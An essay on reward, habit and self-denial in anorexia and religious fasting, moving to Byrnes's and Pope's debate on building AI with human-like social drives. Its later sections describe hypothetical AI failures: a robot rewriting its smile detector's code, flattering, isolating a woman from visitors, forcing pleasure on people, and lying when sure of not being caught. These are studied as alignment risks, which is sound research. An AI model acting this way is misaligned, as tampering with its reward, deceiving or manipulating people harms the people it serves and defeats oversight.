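Anorexia nervosa is an illness in which people restrict what they eat until they are dangerously thin, usually with an intense fear of gaining weight. In 2011 Jon Arcelus and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found about five deaths a year for every 1,000 patients, nearly six times the rate for other people of the same age. One in five of those deaths was a suicide. Recovery can take decades. Kamryn Eddy and colleagues reported in 2017 that 31 per cent of the women they followed had recovered after about nine years and 63 per cent after about 22.

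Hunger strikes and religious fasts differ from anorexia in what ends them, though a hunger striker and a patient may look alike to an outsider. The strikers of 1981 had demands and stopped when the strike ended, and a monk eats on feast days. Many people with anorexia keep restricting their food even when they want to recover, and no concession would make them stop. Some historical cases are hard to classify. Catherine of Siena, who died in 1380 at 33 after years of eating very little, said she was unable to eat, and historians still argue over whether she was ill.

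Reward may play a large part at the start of anorexia. *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa* proposes that a teenager's dieting first brings her compliments, satisfaction at meeting a hard goal and a sense of self-control. With repetition, dieting becomes a habit that she continues even when she no longer wants the result. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa*, a 2023 review, describes a similar shift from pursuing a goal to responding automatically to cues.

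Karin Foerde and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2015. They asked 21 women in hospital with anorexia and 21 healthy women to rate foods for taste and healthiness. In a brain scanner, the women then repeatedly chose between one of the foods and another they had rated as neutral. The patients chose high-fat foods less often than the healthy women did, and while choosing they showed more activity in the dorsal (upper) striatum, which many researchers associate with habit. Activity in the circuits linking the striatum to the frontal cortex was also related to how much the patients ate at a meal the next day, so the task seems relevant to real eating.

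Later findings complicate the habit explanation. *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (2024) reports that once patients have regained weight, activity in their dorsal striatum during these choices no longer differs significantly from other people's, but they still avoid the same foods. The brain may change first and behaviour later. The extra activity may also have been an effect of starvation, or may have little to do with why they avoid the food.

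There is also evidence that patients deliberate. *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice* (2026) reports that women with anorexia weigh up evidence about foods in much the same way as healthy women. Healthy women relied on the hippocampus, a region important for memory, whereas patients also used the striatum. This suggests that the patients were using different information in a normal process of choice, rather than acting without thinking. In 2016, Lauren Godier and colleagues tested whether people with anorexia are generally prone to habit. In two studies with 36 patients in all, patients were as able as other people to stop making a learned response once it was no longer rewarded. The tasks did not involve food, so patients could still have a habit confined to food.

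Food may be less rewarding to these patients, or more frightening. *When tasty becomes threatening* (2026) describes research in which they rated food as less pleasant than healthy people did. *From Desire to Dread* (2021) argues that fear of gaining weight largely determines what they eat, and notes that the nucleus accumbens can produce dread as well as desire. If so, a patient who leaves her dinner is avoiding something that feels terrible to her rather than resisting something delicious. Nearly all these studies tested women who were already ill, so they can't show whether the altered response came before the dieting or resulted from it.

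Anorexia, however, is a serious problem for the view that approval explains all self-denial. The compliments that may have encouraged the first diet usually stop. Parents plead with the patient to eat, friends are frightened, and the people she loves most disapprove. On Byrnes's theory, their disapproval should punish her for restricting, but she often continues for years. She might be imagining other admirers, such as strangers on the internet who praise thinness, but habit and fear seem more likely explanations. A behaviour that persists through habit after its rewards have gone fails both the objects standard and the prediction standard.

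### Whether renunciation could count against reward

No single act of self-denial can rule out a stronger reward behind it. A man who fasts in secret may be rewarded by pride in his secrecy or, if he feels no pride, by picturing God. Collman makes this objection to inferring rewards from choices. More extreme examples don't answer it, because a defender of the reward explanation can always suppose a larger hidden reward.

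Byrnes's theory is specific enough to make some predictions, though. In his account, Approval Reward varies from person to person and is very weak in some sociopaths, whose bodies react less to other people. Researchers could measure that reaction without asking anyone to fast. If people who barely respond to admiration kept long, difficult fasts as often as everyone else, approval could hardly be what sustains fasting in general.

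The theory also implies that a fast should become harder when people whom the person fasting admires turn against it. The Irish hunger strikes can't settle whether this happens, because most of the families who intervened did so when the men were too ill to decide for themselves.

Solitude would be another test. Byrnes is undecided about whether imagined approval can sustain pride indefinitely or whether pride needs real approval from time to time, and he presents the two sides as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist points out that people deprived of company tend to become mentally unstable. If pride does need real approval, hermits who receive no visitors should give up their austerities sooner than monks who live in communities, other things being equal. If the hermits lasted just as long, either imagined approval is enough or something besides approval keeps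 them going. The test is therefore useful only once the theory includes a definite answer about whether pride needs real approval.

A better study could start in monasteries, where newcomers usually spend some years as novices before taking permanent vows. Researchers could measure each novice's sexual desire, religious belief and response to praise on arrival, then check ten years later who is still there and still celibate. If belief strongly predicted this outcome but response to praise did not, the case that approval motivates them would be much weaker. If sexual desire had faded more in those who stayed than in people of the same age outside, that would support the Buddhist claim that training can change what a person wants.

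## What the human evidence implies for AI built with human-like drives

Some people are kind and honest even when it is against their interests, and their innate drives probably help make them that way. This suggests building an AI with similar drives that learns from them as a person does, in the hope that it will acquire similar values. Byrnes sets out this proposal in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026. Engineers would work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce people's social feelings, remove the parts they don't want, such as rage and the lust for power, and write the rest into the machine's reward function, the code that determines how much reward it gets. The machine would then learn its values from experience rather than having them specified directly, so any confidence in those values would have to come from understanding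 the process that produced them.

Quintin Pope defended this approach on the podcast AXRP in 2023 by comparing two ways to copy a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but it leaves out anything the photographer didn't think to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Someone who paints a copy by hand gets some of those things right without knowing they matter. Pope argued that people can't list everything they value, so it is safer to copy the process that gave them their values than to write a list and forget something. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested instead that developers keep adjusting an AI towards whatever people want, since the people are still there to consult. Pope doubted that any method could direct a learner towards an arbitrary goal.

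The proposal is to build AI that learns continually from reward, as brains do. Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting human text, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that they absorb human values from that text. Heylighen adds that they have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, because they never had to keep themselves alive. If he is right, building in drives could create a danger that language models don't pose. But developers also train language models with rewards, so the contrast is not that sharp. Byrnes expects AI to become more brain-like, but Asterisk points out that if language models can manage without brain-like learning, his theory of the brain is of little use to AI safety.

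### Judging a copy by reward instead of fitness

People who expect AI to acquire unintended goals often cite contraception. They argue that humans use it even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and that an AI might depart just as far from what its developers trained it for. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope objects that this is the wrong comparison. Evolution changes genes only once a generation, and the brain does its learning between those changes. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, and none of them depends on how many descendants the person will have. AI developers adjust the model itself at every step, which is much closer to how reward changes a person than to how evolution does.

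Another problem with the contraception argument, as Pope points out, is that a modern woman learned in a city, from the rewards available there, rather than on the savannah. A hunter-gatherer with the same genes would be the result of a separate training run, so comparing the two women doesn't show how a trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

Pope and Turner would rather study how reward produces values within a lifetime, because there are billions of people to learn from, each with slightly different circuitry and a different upbringing, whereas humans evolved only once. Pope once estimated, by his own account without much thought, that about 66 per cent of our expectations about what trained systems will want should come from human lifetimes and 4 per cent from evolution. He finds the human evidence fairly encouraging. Someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future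 without them, and he doubts that giving her much more power would change that. Turner adds that some people do come to care about particular things in the world, so there must be an explanation of how, whereas an idea for a new kind of mind may have no working version.

Pope seems right that fitness is the wrong measure of what a learner does with its rewards, but fitness does show how well those rewards were chosen. Sweetness was a good guide to nourishment until sweets became easy to buy. An engineer who wants a kind machine and rewards it for making people smile is relying on a similar proxy, so contraception and sweets remain a warning about choosing rewards. Experiments with drugs and electrodes are better evidence of what a learner does with its rewards once they have been chosen.

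### Finding the right drives

One participant in a discussion with Pope argued that reward circuitry hardly varies between people because evolution has already found it. The participant saw a difficulty for AI designers, who would have to find it themselves through a search that would look a lot like evolution.

Pope replied that values can't be very sensitive to the details of the circuitry, because people born blind lack every reward that relies on sight and still end up with human values. He also thinks that slightly strengthening whatever makes dogs rewarding would produce someone who likes dogs a bit more, rather than someone who wants to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. Designers could also train a reward function on human judgements, which evolution could not do.

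The example of blindness supports Pope's argument less than he suggests, because a blind child still hears her mother's voice and feels her touch. Her social rewards are intact, and she has lost only one of the senses that trigger them. Some sociopaths are a closer comparison if, as Byrnes suspects, their social drives are very weak. They can grow up in the same homes as other people and turn out very different. An AI that copied human drives but left out a circuit needed for the social ones might resemble these sociopaths more than it resembled a blind person.

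Byrnes expects any copy of the circuitry behind human social behaviour to be incomplete. At best, he hopes researchers will understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of that behaviour. Designers therefore won't be able to predict a machine's behaviour just by looking at people, as they could if it were like a person in every respect. They will need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral feelings, and Byrnes says nobody has written the textbook on it.

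Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested maternal instinct as a narrower model. It gives him hope because it lets a baby strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. The Asterisk article proposes comparing the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts, which could turn Hinton's idea into a research programme. It also cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain trains itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

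### A drive that rewards smiles

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, explains Pope and Turner's theory with an example similar to Turner's about pizza. A friend's smile rewards a woman and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit him or tell a joke. Eventually, his presence alone makes her want to spend time with him.

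*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that used trainers' facial expressions to predict the feedback they had given by pressing keys. In a test on recorded sessions, an agent could learn from these predictions alone, though they needed to be much more accurate.

In 2002 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would try to make people happy. In Heylighen's retelling, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by imagining a machine that measures happiness by counting smiling faces and fills the universe with microscopic smileys. Hibbard answered that confusing smileys with happiness would hardly be intelligent. But as Byrnes points out, a machine can understand exactly what its designers meant and still not want it. What it wants depends on which of its thoughts gained value during training.

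Suppose a household robot receives reward whenever its camera detects a smile. For a year it has mended an elderly woman's things and told her jokes, and she has smiled when pleased. The robot could have learned any of the wants below from this experience, and each would lead it to spend a free afternoon differently.

| What the robot wants | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The woman to be happy | Mends a radio for her to enjoy alone | 3 |
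| The woman to smile at it | Praises her worst painting | 8 |
| To see smiling faces | Watches recordings of her laughing | 50 |
| High output from its smile detector | Rewrites the detector's code | 1,000 |

The four standards give these verdicts:

| Standard | Which robots are aligned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Only the one that rewrites the code | No other robot wants the signal itself |
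| Prediction | Only the one that rewrites the code, if its forecasts are accurate | The others undervalue options that would bring more reward |
| Objects | The other three | Her happiness, her smile and a smiling face were all present when the rewards came |
| Pleasure | Cannot tell | Nobody knows whether the robot enjoys anything |

Nearly everyone would prefer the robot that mends the radio, but it fails the signal and prediction standards. Although it meets the objects standard, the flatterer meets it too.

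If the robot has told thousands of successful jokes before it finds out about its detector, blocking should keep the detector from gaining much value. A robot that began as a language model might lack this protection, because it would have read about reward functions before it saw its first smile.

If a robot is rewarded when a woman smiles, training may not separate wanting her to be happy from wanting her to smile, because the two usually go together. The robot would be rewarded when she smiles politely on a sad day but not when she is happily reading with a straight face, so further training would push it towards flattery.

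The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic. They have argued that future AI will learn mainly from its own experience, and that getting it to care about human welfare is fairly straightforward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes strongly disagrees that it is. If a machine's reward depends on people's approval, for example, it could get more reward by forcing people to express approval. One participant in the discussion of his essay expected AI researchers to answer that a machine can't force anyone while it is still forming its values, so it would never learn to value force. That could hold for a machine that stopped learning early, but one that kept learning from reward might discover later that force works.

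### How closely a machine should follow its rewards

Pope accepts that people fail to maximise their reward, and thinks this is good. In the same discussion, another participant imagined a button that would kill everyone else and give whoever pressed it maximum reward. Most people would refuse to press it because of values they already have. Pope wrote that if trained systems reliably ended up pursuing reward itself, a sufficiently powerful AI would most likely wirehead as soon as it could.

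Following rewards loosely is not inherently safer. Suppose the robot learns early on to discourage the woman's visitors because she smiles at it less when they are there. Later she is lonely and hardly smiles at all. A robot that followed its rewards closely would give up the habit, but one whose early values had become fixed might keep her visitors away for years. One reader of Byrnes would therefore have an AI follow a reliably good reward function as closely as possible and accept a small risk of wireheading. That would be reasonable with such a reward function, but nobody has one yet, and an AI that closely follows a flawed one takes on its flaws.

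Byrnes's dilemma, that a learner with perfectly accurate values would want to wirehead, is a more serious problem in a machine than in a person. People can't reach their reward signal just by thinking; they need a drug or a surgeon, and both have drawbacks. Byrnes notes that code is much easier to alter than a brain. If human decency depends partly on the signal being hard to reach, an AI with a faithful copy of human drives could lose that decency as soon as it learned to edit its own software.

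In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard reports Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's finding that reinforcement learning agents will choose to wirehead when they can. He thinks he differs from these agents. He says he avoids methamphetamine addiction because his motives concern the world as he understands it, and he knows what addiction would do. He designed agents with goals of this kind and gave examples in which they do not deceive themselves.

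People who turn down a reward they have already tried give Hibbard's view only limited support. The veterans who gave up heroin feared arrest, illness and their families' disapproval, but a machine that changed one number in its own code might face none of these, particularly if nobody noticed. Experienced meditators are a better comparison because their bliss has few drawbacks for them, but it may not involve a strong reward signal. No human group has had free, safe and unlimited access to a reward signal known to be strong.

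### Which social drives to copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from 2026, Byrnes sorts the human social drives that he considers most relevant.

| Drive | What is rewarding | Would he copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Thinking that a friend feels good | Yes |
| Approval Reward | Thinking that a friend feels good about oneself | Yes |
| Schadenfreude Reward | Thinking that an enemy is suffering | No |
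| Provocation Reward | Upsetting an enemy, as in picking a fight | No |

Byrnes suspects that hostile drives are friendly ones that reverse when the brain registers the other person as an enemy rather than a friend. An engineer could then build a machine that always registers people as friends. It could still oppose a bully out of concern for the victims. But in his theory, people understand an emotion partly by briefly feeling it themselves, so a machine with no capacity for spite might fail to recognise it in others. He thinks the machine might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He sees no use in this project for some other drives, including loneliness, lust and the wish to be feared.

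The machine would also need a way to decide whose feelings count. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, which also respond to some animals and toys. The machine might ignore human suffering if its sympathy were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it were too broad. Byrnes would tune the machine's sympathy to people and rely on their concern for animals to protect animals.

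Sympathy Reward has an advantage over a reward for smiles because it depends on what the machine believes. Watching old recordings wouldn't satisfy a robot that knew the woman was no happier. But if sympathy made a powerful machine want only to increase pleasure, the machine might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter feels best. Most people would hate either outcome, even though the machine would genuinely want others to feel pleasure.

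Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this. He thinks it leads people to take pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what others want, and that a machine with the same kind of pride would not force pleasure on anyone. He argues that a workable balance between the two drives should exist. Very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy has no effect, so a level in between should help without taking over.

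It may be hard to find a setting that stays safe. Suppose ordinary help gives a person 5 units of pleasure and a forced heroin drip gives 100. The machine multiplies the pleasure by w, the strength of its sympathy, and subtracts 50 from any plan that overrides someone's wishes. It will force the drip on people if

100w − 50 > 5w

which is true when w is above about 0.53. A machine with w at 0.1 would therefore leave them alone. But if it later invents a treatment that gives 10,000 units, the limit falls to about 0.005, and the same machine will now use force. This example assumes that the penalty stays at 50 however terrible the plan is. Pride might instead grow with the size of the wrong, in which case the machine could remain safe as it became more capable, but someone would have to show that it does.

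The machine might also change what people want instead of using force. Byrnes worries that it could gradually shift social norms, without quite intending to, until people welcomed the drip. The optimist in his notes replies that a machine able to plan ahead would notice where the changes were leading and object. The pessimist points out that human culture has changed a great deal with hardly anyone planning it. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable.

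### Upbringing, power and isolation

Upbringing shapes people as well as drives do, so some people suggest raising the machine in a loving family. A good home works for a child partly because she has the drives to respond to it. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that the stories often end with serious injuries. He thinks a family upbringing would probably work for a machine with human-like drives, but he doubts that it would be practical. A machine that learned 1,000 times as fast as a person could get through twenty years of experience in a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take about 30 weeks without a break, unless several copies held the conversations at once, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

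Byrnes suggests that videos could replace much of the human contact, with labels showing which people the machine should admire. Videos could teach sympathy, but they can't provide Approval Reward, because the people in them don't react to the machine. The machine would also have no human body or childhood friends, and would keep learning long after it left its designers' care. Grown children who move far away often drop the habits their parents taught them, and a machine might do the same if other habits brought more reward.

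An AI built with human-like drives would lack the rough equality of power that helps keep people decent. One critic of Pope and Turner observed that people are not very well aligned with animals, which are much weaker, and that someone who had held absolute power since childhood would probably treat others badly. Pope replied that nobody can say whether kindness would survive such a difference in power without knowing how kindness forms. No bird can lift a ton, he noted, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft. Another participant pointed to vegans, who care about creatures that have no power over them. Vegans show that human drives can produce such concern, but most people have roughly the same drives and eat meat, so copying the drives would not reliably produce it.

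Byrnes uses his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist in his discussion concludes that nothing would stop a superintelligent machine from lying if it were sure of never being caught. Worse, if it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist answers that Byrnes dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. That suggests he takes pride in being honest and isn't mainly afraid of being caught. Byrnes thinks such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires it in the right way.

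Rewarding a machine with approval could easily teach it to take pride in seeming honest rather than in being honest. People approve of those who seem honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn because it affects how others react right away. He would start with a different drive, a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding, which he suspects is how he came to care about the truth himself. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being one. A machine that loved understanding might likewise come to admire honest thinkers and take pride in sharing what it had found out. Byrnes's current favourite plan is to have such a machine advise people about the dangers of AI and leave the decisions to them, though he writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others he can think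 of seem even worse to him.

If pride needs occasional real approval to keep it from drifting, Byrnes's optimist hopes that engineers could find a setting in the machine that removes the need. The pessimist doubts it. If the machine keeps learning from people's reactions, it may eventually find situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which winning their approval no longer means doing what they would want. If it stops learning from them, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. A rule against deceiving people, for example, might not cover a kind of influence that nobody had imagined when the machine learned the rule. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards letting the machine keep learning, since people have always had to live with that risk.
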